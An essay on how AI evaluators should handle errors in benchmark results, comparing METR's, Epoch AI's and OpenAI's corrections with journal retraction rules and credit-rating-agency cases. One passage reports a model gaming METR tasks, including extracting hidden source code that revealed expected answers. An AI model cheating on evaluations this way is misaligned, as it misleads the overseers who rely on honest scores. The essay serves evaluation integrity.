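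METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can test assumptions that its own staff might not. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In the new fit, difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

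ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human times using code written almost entirely by AI. METR averages only the successful human attempts. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of METR's own variations lowered them. This difference is a good argument for releasing data, since a team that checks itself tends to test the assumptions it already doubts. The horizons' doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the trend, and asked METR for the data.

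### Mistakes and judgement calls

METR's penalty was an error because the program did not calculate what METR had set out to calculate. Including the public tasks, or ignoring failed human attempts, is a judgement call, because competent people who know all the facts can disagree about it. Evaluators need to explain their judgement calls and, if a call changes the result a lot, give the numbers that the alternative would produce.

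As OpenAI reported, METR roughly halved its estimate for GPT-5.4 by not counting successes achieved by cheating. Excluding those successes was a judgement call. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported a far more extreme case. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested on its standard harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

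| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 6 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | – | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | About 13 hours | Over 270 hours | – |

Each way of scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, which are the most informative. METR published all three figures and called none of them a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

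An evaluator can still misapply its own rule. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. If a reviewer disqualified a clever but permitted solution, the score would be wrong by METR's definition.

An evaluator could pass off an error as a judgement call, just as it could call one an update. METR could have tried this with its penalty on slopes. When it later compared curves, it found that giving every model the same slope predicted unseen tasks best, so some restriction on the slope was defensible. But the penalty had been pulling slopes towards zero, which nobody at METR tried to defend, and METR called the problem a mistake. A useful test is whether the evaluator recorded the choice and its reason before anyone complained.

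### When an error is material

A material error is one that could change what a reader concludes or decides. Evaluators have no agreed way to decide which errors are material, but accountants have debated the question for decades. Many American companies used to treat a misstatement of less than 5% as too small to matter. In 1999 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, said in Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 that companies could start with a percentage but could not rely on it alone. Under the bulletin, an error is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Even a small error can be material if, for example, it hides a change in a trend, turns a loss into a profit or makes the company appear to meet the terms of a loan.

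Evaluators could apply four tests, and METR's mistake shows how differently they behave.

**Is the corrected value outside the original confidence interval?** This test is popular because it is easy, but the interval only measures how much the estimate varies with the choice of tasks and attempts. METR produces it by drawing random selections of both from its data and refitting the curve each time. Before the fix, every refit contained the same penalty, so the interval could not have revealed the mistake. The test would almost certainly have passed the mistake as harmless, because correcting it moved the estimate from 14.5 hours to 12, well within the interval of 5.3 to 66. Yet the 2.5-hour difference comes from analysing the same runs in two ways, so chance in the selection doesn't explain it. A wide interval is a reason to distrust the number, but it doesn't justify leaving a known mistake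 in it.

**Did the ranking change?** Opus 4.6 had the longest measured horizon both before and after the fix. An error that inflates the results of all the strong models will usually leave their order unchanged, so checking the ranking will usually miss it. The check can also raise a false alarm, because a trivial correction may swap two models that are practically tied. METR advised in January 2026 that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A changed ranking should matter only if the evaluator had claimed that one model was better than the other.

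**Did the result cross a threshold that somebody uses?** This is the most important test when a developer has promised safeguards above a certain score, because a one-point error can then decide whether the developer applies them. The evaluator may not know which thresholds its readers use, but it can list the public ones in its registered plan, including those in developers' policies and in law. No prominent threshold seems to lie between 12 and 14.5 hours, so METR's mistake looks immaterial on this test.

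An error matters more if it pushes results in a consistent direction, because random errors partly cancel out when a reader compares many models. METR's error raised the strongest models' results and tended to lower the weakest models' results, which made progress look faster than it was.

A simplified example shows how much such a bias can mislead. Suppose the best model's true horizon rises from 3 hours to 12 in a year. It has doubled twice, so the doubling time is six months. If a mistake raises only the later estimate, to 14.5 hours, the doubling time appears to be 5.3 months. Using the correct figures, a forecaster would predict that the horizon will reach 167 hours, about a month of human working time, in 23 months. Using the faulty ones, the forecaster would predict 19 months. The bias brings the forecast forward by four months even though it is well within the confidence interval.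 A trend drawn through many models would shift less, but in the same direction.

The error would not have misled every reader. Writing two days after the fix, Cotra concluded that her January forecasts had been too cautious, a conclusion that held whether the horizon was 12 hours or 14.5. She didn't take the number literally and pointed instead to the 19 tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than 8 hours, 14 of which Opus 4.6 had solved at least once. But she works at METR and knows how uncertain the estimates are. A legislator who has seen only the chart is more likely to rely on the slope of the line, which the mistake distorted.

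METR's mistake was therefore material, although it fails three of the four tests. Evaluators should treat an error as material if it reverses a claimed ranking, crosses a known threshold or biases a whole group of results in one direction by enough to alter a trend. They should use the confidence interval only to recognise an error so large that it needs no further argument, not to dismiss one. This rule will catch some errors that few readers care about. That seems acceptable, because the evaluator making the decision is also the organisation that the correction would embarrass, and a more flexible rule would let it decide that almost nothing matters.

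## Choosing between a correction, a warning notice and a withdrawal

An evaluator that finds a material error has to tell readers what to do with the old result. Correcting a few scores when the whole test was unsound will leave people trusting the rest, while withdrawing a result over a mistake that changed it by two points discards useful evidence. Journal editors have faced this choice for decades and written rules for it. Epoch AI faced it in 2026, when it found errors in more than two-fifths of its FrontierMath problems.

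### The options journals use

Many journals follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body that advises editors and publishers. COPE published the current edition of its *Retraction guidelines* in September 2025, along with separate guidance on expressions of concern, the journals' version of a warning notice. The first three tests below follow COPE's guidance and Science Editor's summary, *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*. The fourth comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors.

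| Notice | When an editor should use it | What readers need from it |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The error is small, the conclusions still hold and there is no misconduct | The old text, the new text and the reason |
| Expression of concern | The concern is credible, but the editor can't yet tell whether the article needs a correction or a retraction | The nature of the concern, and later the outcome |
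| Retraction | Clear evidence shows that readers can't rely on the findings | Which article, who is retracting it and why, free to read |
| Retraction with replacement | An honest error requires major changes, but the underlying science is sound and the new version passes review | An explanation of the changes, and links between the versions |

The choice between a correction and a retraction depends on whether the conclusions still hold, not on how many numbers change. Under the previous edition of COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019), a retraction was not usually appropriate if the main findings were still reliable and a correction could deal with the error. Whether an evaluator's conclusions still hold depends on what it claimed. When METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to 12, the claim that the model could often do tasks that take a person many hours still held.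 If METR's headline had been that a model had passed 14 hours for the first time, the new estimate would not have supported it.

After an expression of concern, the editor may find that the article needs no change, issue a correction or retraction, or be unable to resolve the concern. In the last case, the notice may stay up permanently, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. Evaluators will sometimes need to leave a warning up permanently, for example if the developer has retired the model and the saved transcripts don't settle the question. But they could also do so to avoid correcting or withdrawing an embarrassing result. Each warning should therefore have a date by which the evaluator will either resolve the concern or explain why it can't.

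COPE lists honest error and misconduct as separate causes of unreliable work, and states that the purpose of a retraction is to correct the literature, not to punish the authors. Authors who have made a coding mistake are more likely to report it if the notice won't imply misconduct. Readers also need to know the cause, because invented data in one paper is a reason to doubt all of the author's other work, while a coding mistake mostly isn't. If an evaluator writes "an issue affected some scores", readers can't tell whether the cause was error or misconduct.

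Journals retract papers too slowly to be a good model for speed. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013) examined 2,047 retracted biomedical articles and found that retraction took an average of 33 months. The average was about 24 months for articles published after 2002, but part of that drop arose because late retractions of recent articles hadn't happened yet. Andrew Grey, an academic whose work has led to many retractions, told Retraction Watch that even after a journal decides to retract, the notice can take many months to appear. Grey wanted a limit of a few weeks. COPE set no deadline because investigations vary so much in length, but it listed some bad reasons for waiting, such as authors who don't reply; the equivalent for an evaluator would be a developer that doesn't reply.

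Retraction notices are also often unclear. Nancy Chescheir, chair of COPE, the organisation that writes the retraction rules, complained that some state only that the journal has retracted the paper. This is an impression rather than a count, but her position gives it weight.

### How Epoch AI revised FrontierMath

By early 2026 FrontierMath had grown to 350 problems, 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 at research level in Tier 4. The original announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

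Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pooled 127 runs by many models and found that at least one run had solved 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI guessed that endless repetition would raise this to no more than 70%. It gave its original estimate of the error rate as 7%, allowed 10% to be safe, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the day. But a ceiling near 70% is also roughly what one would expect if a third of the problems were impossible to get marked right, so faults in the test probably explain some of the models' apparent limit.

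In January 2026 Epoch AI handled a smaller fault well, with an ordinary correction. It had found mistakes affecting two Tier 4 problems, one in the grader and one in a problem's wording. It fixed both, named the models whose answers now counted as right, adjusted their scores and gave the benchmark a new version number.

On May 11, a notice on the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, announced something much larger. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI wrote that it believed most of the flags were valid and that it would release new scores after a thorough human review. Version 2 followed on June 12, 32 days later. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives these numbers:

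| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter that announced the new version, described the errors as "small but critical". The order of the models was similar to before, but all the scores were higher. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

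The newsletter did not give any model's scores on both versions, so readers couldn't tell from it how much the errors had affected scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro's version 1 scores as 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. Comparing those with Fable 5's scores would not separate the effect of a better test from that of a better model.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, gives one model's scores on both versions, drawn partly from a secondary leaderboard. It puts GPT-5.5 on its highest reasoning setting at about 35.4% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. The corrections could only just explain the whole rise. A score of 35.4% means that GPT-5.5 solved 17 of the 48 private problems. If it had failed all 19 faulty problems and then solved all 12 that Epoch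 AI repaired, it would have solved 29 of the remaining 41, or 71%. That is possible but would take some luck, so the two runs probably differed in other ways too, if only by chance. Each score has a standard error of about seven points.

In journal terms, version 2 was a retraction with replacement, because the error was honest, the idea behind the test was sound, and correcting a few scores would not have been enough. Epoch AI called it a "major update", which understates the change, but stated in the same sentence that 42% of the problems had errors.

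Keeping version 1 online was right, because people need to check what an old article or briefing was quoting, but the labelling could be better. The title of the old Tier 4 page includes "v1, old", but its changelog stops in January 2026, before the review. Someone who follows an old link there can tell that the scores are out of date, but not that many of the problems were faulty. The label "Withdrawn because of errors", with a link to version 2, would have made this clear.

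### Was it right to warn readers before confirming the flags?

The main argument for waiting is that an AI reviewer raises false alarms, and a false alarm about a well-known benchmark would embarrass the evaluator and mislead its readers. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) argues that implementation details that don't show in the reported numbers can create an audit's conclusions. The paper studies audits that change a test's inputs to find out whether the test measures what it should. Checking an answer key is a different exercise, but the same concern applies.

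OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, as possibly broken. A closer review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, confirmed 200 of them (70%). Experienced engineers, five to a task, confirmed 249 (87%).

If only 70% of Epoch AI's flags had been valid, about 23% of FrontierMath problems would still have been faulty, more than four times the share estimated from the original sample check. The warning was therefore justified even on a pessimistic view of the AI reviewer's accuracy. The final share of problems with errors was higher than the share flagged in May, perhaps because the human review found more faults or counted minor ones.

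COPE recommends an expression of concern if resolving a credible doubt will take some time, and gives several months as an example. Epoch AI needed only one month to resolve its case. But a developer can release a new model and advertise its FrontierMath score within a month, and the score would already have appeared in articles and presentations by the time the correction arrived. A mistaken warning would have been easier to correct than a wrong score that had already spread.

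An evaluator still shouldn't publish every flag, because readers will learn to ignore warnings if half its benchmarks carry one at any one time. A sensible compromise is to have people check 20 or 30 randomly chosen flags first, which might take a few days, and to publish the warning if most of them are correct. Epoch AI may have done something like this, since it said it believed most of the flags, but it didn't explain why it believed them.

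The evaluator was also right not to publish corrected scores in May. New scores based on unconfirmed flags might have needed correcting too, whereas a warning commits the evaluator to very little.

The notice gave too little information. It included no expected date for the new scores and no advice on using the old ones in the meantime. It didn't state when the review had begun, so outsiders can't tell how long Epoch AI had the flags before it told anyone.

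### Using the scores during those 32 days

A careful reader could have worked out some of the missing advice. A model has less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer to a FrontierMath problem, so a wrong answer key almost always lowers a model's score rather than raising it, and the old scores were probably too low.

GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on Tiers 1–3. Assuming it failed every faulty problem, it solved 75% of the sound ones if a third of the problems were faulty, or 65% if 23% were. A reader who didn't know which flags were valid could reasonably have taken 50% as a minimum and roughly 65% to 75% as more likely.

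The ranking was safer to use, because a faulty problem usually lowers every model's score by the same amount. Large gaps between models would probably remain if the faults were fixed, but small ones might not. The faults also hid how large some gaps were. Suppose a third of the problems are impossible and two models score 60% and 40%. On the sound problems they score 90% and 60%, so the weaker model fails four times as often as the stronger one, not one and a half times as often, as the published scores suggest.

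An official writing a briefing in late May could therefore have kept a sentence about which models were ahead, with a note about the review, but should have removed any claim that the best models still failed half of these problems. That claim was probably wrong, and people quote such claims to show how far AI has to go.

### Why the sample check missed so much

Bad luck is not a plausible explanation. Epoch AI's announcement didn't give the sample size, but finding errors in 1 in 20 problems implies a sample of at least 20 or so. If 42% of the problems were faulty, a random sample of 20 would contain one or no faulty problems about once in 3,500 tries. A larger sample would make that even less likely.

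The problems added later cannot explain the final count of 128 faulty problems either. FrontierMath's late November 2024 version had 180 problems. If 5% of those (nine) were faulty, 119 of the 120 problems that Epoch AI later added to Tiers 1–3 would also have to be faulty to reach that count.

So the reviewers must have passed many faulty problems. If the true rate in the sample was near 42%, they caught about one faulty problem in eight. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve, and a second reviewer who reads through the author's solution will tend to miss the same mistake the author did. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* about expert-written tasks, which often contain unstated assumptions and fragile grading that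 human annotators can't reliably catch.

The reviewers in 2024 also had no strong second solver to compare with the answer key. None of the models that Epoch AI tested then could solve more than 2% of the problems, so a disagreement between a model and the key was not evidence of an error in the key. By 2026 such disagreements were much more informative. When Epoch AI found a mistake in the wording of one of its public problems that January, several models had already been giving the right answer to the problem as written. If several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, somebody should check the key.

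An evaluator can test its reviewers by putting a realistic mistake into each of 20 sound problems, mixing these in with the others and counting how many of the mistakes the reviewers find. If they find five, the evaluator should assume that they also miss about three-quarters of the real errors, and multiply its estimate by four. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the corrected estimate could still be too low, but it would have been far better than reporting 1 in 20 as though the reviewers missed nothing.

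### When to retire a whole test

Epoch AI could repair FrontierMath because the problems were still private and Epoch could work out the correct answers. OpenAI decided that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test it released in August 2024, could not be repaired.

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a real software fault from one of 12 public Python projects and checks its fix with hidden tests. To build the benchmark, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

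The first was faulty grading. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a specific function name that the task didn't mention. Others checked for fixes for bugs that the task didn't describe. The audit covered only these hard tasks, but the 82 faulty ones make up 16% of the full 500. If an honest model can't solve those 82, its highest possible score is about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

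OpenAI could have repaired 82 tasks, but it could not repair the contamination. The projects and their fixes are public, and all three leading models that OpenAI probed had memorised some of them. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included details from the project's release notes.

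Faulty tests lower a score and memorised answers raise it, by amounts that differ from model to model. A reader of the old FrontierMath scores could at least guess that they were too low, but nobody can work out what a score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified should have been. That seems the best reason to retire a benchmark.

Retiring a test is different from withdrawing its results. OpenAI still thinks SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal when it was new, and it didn't withdraw its earlier scores. That decision is defensible, but readers who use old scores to track trends need to know roughly when those scores stopped being reliable, and OpenAI gave no date. OpenAI's own models also compete on the test, so a third-party evaluator would have been a more convincing judge.

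Replacing a test too quickly can repeat the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the successor, then audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. It withdrew its endorsement explicitly, writing "we retract our earlier recommendation". Auditing the test before recommending it would have saved developers some trouble. By then, the best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% were sound, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so it would be unsafe to assume that faults only lower scores. Some of the tests were too lax and accepted incomplete work.

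A test can also become useless without containing any errors. Fable 5 scores 87% and 88% on the new FrontierMath, which leaves little room to separate the best models. When the test can no longer separate them, Epoch AI should stop adding scores and explain why, but it won't need to withdraw the existing scores because they will still be correct.

Readers would benefit from a single place to look up which tests are sound. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) announced one, Benchmark Reviews, in which Epoch AI audits the quality of benchmarks. Its categories include "verified", "flawed" and "not enough info". The third is useful because it stops people from treating an unexamined test as sound.

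### Matching the notice to the error

The table applies these rules to the faults evaluators are most likely to encounter. The error is assumed to be material in every row except the first two.

| What the evaluator has found | What to publish | What to do with the old result |
|---|---|---|
| A slip that changes no result, such as a misspelt model name | A changelog entry | Fix it |
| New data or a better method, with no mistake in the original | A changelog entry that calls it a revision | Keep it, labelled with its version |
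| Wrong code, settings or grades, and the evaluator can compute the right number | A correction | Replace it, and show the old number in the notice |
| Credible signs of an error that will take more than a few days to confirm | A warning notice, with a date for the next update | Keep it, with the warning beside it |
| Faults in so many tasks that most scores will change | A warning notice at once, then a withdrawal with replacement | Move it to a page marked as withdrawn |
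| A result that is certainly wrong, with no way to recompute it | A withdrawal | Keep it visible, marked as withdrawn |
| A result that may be wrong, with no way to check it | A permanent warning notice that explains why | Keep it, but leave it out of trends and rankings |
| Cheating that the evaluator's own rules should have excluded | A correction if the transcripts survive, otherwise a withdrawal | As for the notice chosen |
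| A payment or job offer that the report left out | A correction that discloses it, or a withdrawal if it may have shaped the result and nobody independent can recheck the work | Keep it only if an independent check supports it |
| Invented or deliberately altered data | A withdrawal that names misconduct, after an outsider has investigated | Mark it as withdrawn, and warn readers about the same person's other results |
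| Test questions in the models' training data | A retirement notice for the test, and a warning on the affected scores | Keep the scores from before the leak |

The row on undisclosed interests is stricter than many evaluators would like, because COPE treats failure to disclose a major conflict of interest as grounds for retraction even if nobody has found a mistake in the numbers. An evaluator can avoid retraction if another organisation reruns the test and gets the same answer.

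A typical correction might look like the one below, which continues the invented case of model Q. A warning notice would replace the new figure with the likely direction of the error and the date of the next update. A withdrawal would explain why there is no new figure.

> **Correction, March 9.** On February 2 we wrongly reported that model Q solved 70 of 194 hacking tasks (36%, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 43%) with a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt. The correct result is 79 of 194 (41%, interval 34% to 48%). We ask readers to stop using the old figure. This changes our conclusion, because Q's score is now above the 40% at which its developer has promised extra safeguards, although the interval still includes lower values. An honest mistake in our code made our grader reject correct answers to 12 tasks if they ended with a blank line, and Q had solved nine of those tasks.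 An outside researcher reported the mistake on March 2, and a colleague who had not worked on the test confirmed it on March 5. We showed this notice to the developer on March 6 and made no changes at its request. The same mistake affected our result with a limit of 50 million tokens, which rises from 84 tasks (43%) to 95 (49%), but not our findings about Q's safeguards. We used this grader on four other models and will publish their corrected results by March 23. We now test every grader on known correct answers before using it. The original report is still online, with this notice at the top. Readers can send questions or report further errors to our corrections team.

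## Re-scoring every result that a faulty method touched

In the sample notice about model Q, the faulty grader had also scored four other models. Errors often spread this way because an evaluator uses the same grader, harness or formula for everything it tests. Fixing the method is usually quick, but fixing the results requires finding every score the old method produced, and some of the models may no longer be available to test.

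Credit rating agencies have had this problem for much longer than AI evaluators, and one fault in their software can affect the grades of hundreds of bonds. They have handled such faults badly enough that American and European regulators now have rules about them.

### How an agency rates a debt

The European Union (2024) defines a credit rating as an opinion on the creditworthiness of a borrower or a debt, issued using a defined ranking of categories. In practice it is a letter grade. The top grade at Standard & Poor's (S&P) is AAA, the next is AA+, and each step is called a notch. The borrower, or the bank that arranges the debt, usually pays for the rating.

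For complicated products, analysts enter data about the debt into a rating model, a computer program that estimates how likely investors are to lose money and suggests a grade. A committee then decides the final rating and can depart from the suggestion. This discretion is sensible because the model may miss something important, but it also allows a committee that learns of a mistake in the model to keep the old rating and justify this as judgement.

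### Moody's and the CPDO notes

In the summer of 2006, Moody's began working out how to rate a new product, the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO). Investors bought notes from a specially created company, which earned income by insuring against defaults by large corporations. The company replaced its insurance contracts about every six months, and heavy leverage magnified the gain or loss each time. The notes promised two percentage points more than a standard interest rate for ten years. Moody's built a rating model for them and gave the first ones Aaa, its highest grade.

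In January 2007, an analyst in New York investigated why Moody's model and an investment bank's model gave different outputs. The analyst found a coding error that had raised Moody's output by 1.5 to 3.5 notches (Securities and Exchange Commission [SEC], 2010). A note that deserved Aa3 could have come out three notches higher, at Aaa, the top rating. The error affected the notes of 11 issuers, worth just under $1 billion in total.

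Moody's fixed the code on February 12 but did not change the ratings. Senior staff on the European rating committee knew about the error. One had already written to the chair that the risk to Moody's reputation was a reason to pick other assumptions within a possible range, rather than allow even "a hint that the model has a bug". In April the committee voted against any downgrades. Because the notes were performing well, the committee could not have justified a downgrade without announcing the error. It also considered Moody's bad press, the effect on investors who had relied on the ratings, and its wish not to prove a competitor's criticism right. Moody's own principles prohibited holding back a rating change for reasons like these.

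The committee began downgrading the notes in January 2008, citing recent market movements without mentioning the error. The *Financial Times* revealed the error that May, 16 months after the analyst found it. Moody's then investigated, admitted that some committee members had considered inappropriate factors, and dismissed three managers. According to Fortune (2010), the SEC's staff had recommended a civil case. The SEC declined to pursue fraud charges because it was unsure whether American law covered decisions made in France and Britain, but it published a report of its investigation as a warning to the industry.

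The committee member's email describes a temptation that AI evaluators will face too. If an evaluator fixes a bug and a well-known score drops by ten points, it could look for another defensible change, such as a larger token budget, that brings the score back up. Each change might be reasonable, but readers would see a score that had hardly moved. The evaluator should first fix only the bug, recompute its results and publish them, then make other improvements under a new version number. Epoch AI did something like this in January 2026, when it gave separate version numbers to a routine software upgrade and the next day's error fixes.

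### Moody's and the mortgage models

In a later case involving many more ratings, Moody's rated American mortgage securities from 2010 through 2013 using models outsourced from a corporate affiliate. The SEC (2018) found that Moody's had not set up effective controls over these models or applied the controls it already had. Moody's eventually corrected more than 650 ratings, on securities with a face value of over $49 billion, partly because of errors in the models. In 54 other instances, it had issued a rating that differed materially from the model's output without recording why.

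Moody's paid $15 million to settle these charges, without admitting or denying them, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The charges concerned poor controls, and in its announcement the SEC did not accuse anyone of hiding the errors or say who had found them. An SEC official complained in the announcement that the regulator had already put Moody's on notice about its duties, so warnings and bad publicity evidently had not been enough.

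Many AI evaluators also depend on software they did not write. Epoch AI and other evaluators use Inspect, a framework built by AISI, to run their tests. A fault in a shared framework could affect several organisations' results at once, and each might assume that somebody else had checked the code. An evaluator should include the framework in its record of code versions and rerun a few known cases after every upgrade.

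### S&P and the two trillion dollars

On August 5, 2011, S&P sent the US Treasury a draft explaining why it was about to lower the country's rating from AAA to AA+. The Treasury found that the draft overstated deficits over the next ten years by $2 trillion.

The mistake concerned a new law that capped government spending. The Congressional Budget Office had calculated that the law would save $2.1 trillion compared with a forecast in which spending grew with inflation, at about 2.5% a year. S&P instead subtracted the $2.1 trillion from a forecast in which spending grew with the whole economy, at about 5% a year. Against that higher forecast, the law would have saved more than $4 trillion.

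Standard & Poor's (2011) published the old and new figures the next day.

| Projected US government debt | Draft | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $14.7 trillion (81% of GDP) | $14.5 trillion (79%) |
| 2021 | $22.1 trillion (93%) | $20.1 trillion (85%) |

S&P's analysts acknowledged the mistake to the Treasury that Friday afternoon, but S&P went ahead with the downgrade later the same day. S&P argued that its ratings are based mainly on the next three to five years, for which the figures barely changed, and that its main concerns included politicians' unwillingness to deal with the debt. In a statement reposted by ENEWSPF (2011), the Treasury official John Bellows accused S&P of replacing an economic reason with a political one. He pointed out that S&P had wanted the law to save $4 trillion and had criticised it for saving only about $2 trillion, so S&P could hardly treat $2 trillion as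 trivial.

People who had no stake in the rating disagreed as well. The economist John Taylor, in Economics One's *Treasury Versus S&P on the Downgrade* (2011), called it a difference in assumptions and thought it was reasonable to worry about faster spending growth. Donald Marron, writing for the Tax Policy Center, called the error understandable but remarkably sloppy. Marron thought a country with debt of 85% of GDP might well not deserve an AAA rating, but that S&P had dismissed the change too quickly.

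Marron's view seems the most convincing. S&P had mixed two incompatible forecasts. It could have made a judgement call that Congress would break its own spending caps, but it didn't say it had done that. John Chambers, its head of sovereign ratings, agreed with the Treasury about which forecast to use, according to the Inquirer's *US lays out argument against S&P downgrade*. S&P later claimed, in a letter published in The Bond Buyer as *S&P Defends Its Downgrade*, that there had been no "error" and that it had only adjusted its assumptions.

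S&P corrected its debt figures but did not change the rating. The following Monday it downgraded other institutions whose credit depended on the government's, including the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and five insurance groups. Investors did not seem to think American debt had become riskier. The Congressional Research Service's *Standard & Poor’s Downgrade of U.S. Government Long-Term Debt* notes that the government's ten-year borrowing cost fell that day, and that the other two big agencies had kept the government at their top rating. The fall in borrowing cost doesn't prove S&P wrong, because frightened investors often buy government bonds whatever the rating.

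Even if the downgrade was right, S&P gave outsiders little reason to believe that it had reconsidered. Bellows complained that it had not taken even one more day. Its analysts had already reached a conclusion when they learned of the mistake, and people in that position tend to keep their conclusion. An evaluator's independent reviewer should therefore see the corrected number without the draft report and apply the threshold the evaluator registered in advance. This might delay publication by a day or two.

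If S&P had restored the AAA rating, it would also have needed to review the downgrades of insurers and mortgage companies that followed from the first one. An evaluator's list of affected results should likewise include everything it calculated from a wrong score, such as trend lines and combined indexes.

### The duty to publish errors

When S&P downgraded the United States, the SEC was already considering a rule that would make rating agencies post notices of "significant errors" on their websites. S&P objected in an 84-page letter dated three days after the downgrade (Insurance Journal, 2011). According to ProPublica's *What's a 'Significant Error'?*, S&P did not want the SEC to define the term, and S&P's own policy largely let the firm decide which errors were significant. Moody's and Fitch raised no major concerns about the proposal.

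The SEC adopted the final version, Rule 17g-8, in August 2014. Its text, *Policies, procedures, and internal controls* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), still doesn't define "significant", but it limits the duty to errors that may change current ratings. The EU's version is Article 8 of Regulation 1060/2009, which ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, publishes online.

| Duty | United States | European Union |
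|---|---|---|
| Announce the error | Promptly, on the agency's website, if it is significant and may change current ratings | Immediately, to ESMA and every affected borrower, and on the website if it affects ratings |
| Identify the affected ratings | State which version of the method each rating used | Immediately disclose which ratings the error is likely to affect |
| Review them | Apply material changes in method consistently to all current ratings they cover | Within six months, with the ratings under observation until then |
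| Re-rate them | No separate deadline | Re-rate if the review finds that the overall effect changes them |

The American rule requires only that agencies have policies "reasonably designed" to achieve these things, so one late notice might not break it. It is stricter about conflicts of interest. If an agency discovers that a conflict influenced a rating, it must promptly revise or reaffirm the rating. If it has done neither after 15 days, it must put the rating under review and explain why. An evaluator could adopt the same deadline for cases such as a tester negotiating for a job with the developer.

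EU law also separates errors from revisions. An agency must correct errors at once, but before making a material change to its method, it must publish the proposal and take comments for a month. *Article 8(7)* (2023), a Q&A from the regulator ESMA, includes wrong inputs, faulty code and using the wrong version of a model among errors. An agency must report any error that triggers a review of a rating, even if the rating doesn't change. It can't hold the report until it announces the new rating, and may wait only until it can explain the effect.

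These rules would have legally required Moody's to announce the CPDO error in early 2007 and finish its review by about August, six months after it fixed the code. Moody's did not start downgrading until January 2008, and its staff never volunteered the reason.

### Whether the rules improved ratings

There is little evidence on this, and none of it directly tests the duty to publish errors. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) studied corporate bond ratings before and after the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which increased agencies' legal liability for mistaken ratings and led to Rule 17g-8. They found no evidence that ratings became more accurate. The agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings (low grades for companies that did not default), and investors learned less from their downgrades.

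Reason's *Fed Regs Fail* (2015), an article in a libertarian magazine, reports that the agencies rated bonds below investment grade 20% more often than before the law and gave false warnings nearly twice as often. Prices reacted to downgrades about half as much. But the study's data run from 2006 to 2012, and the SEC's *Commission Releases* dates the final rule to August 2014, so the study can't show whether Rule 17g-8 works. The financial crisis also falls in the middle of the period, which makes before-and-after comparisons harder to interpret.

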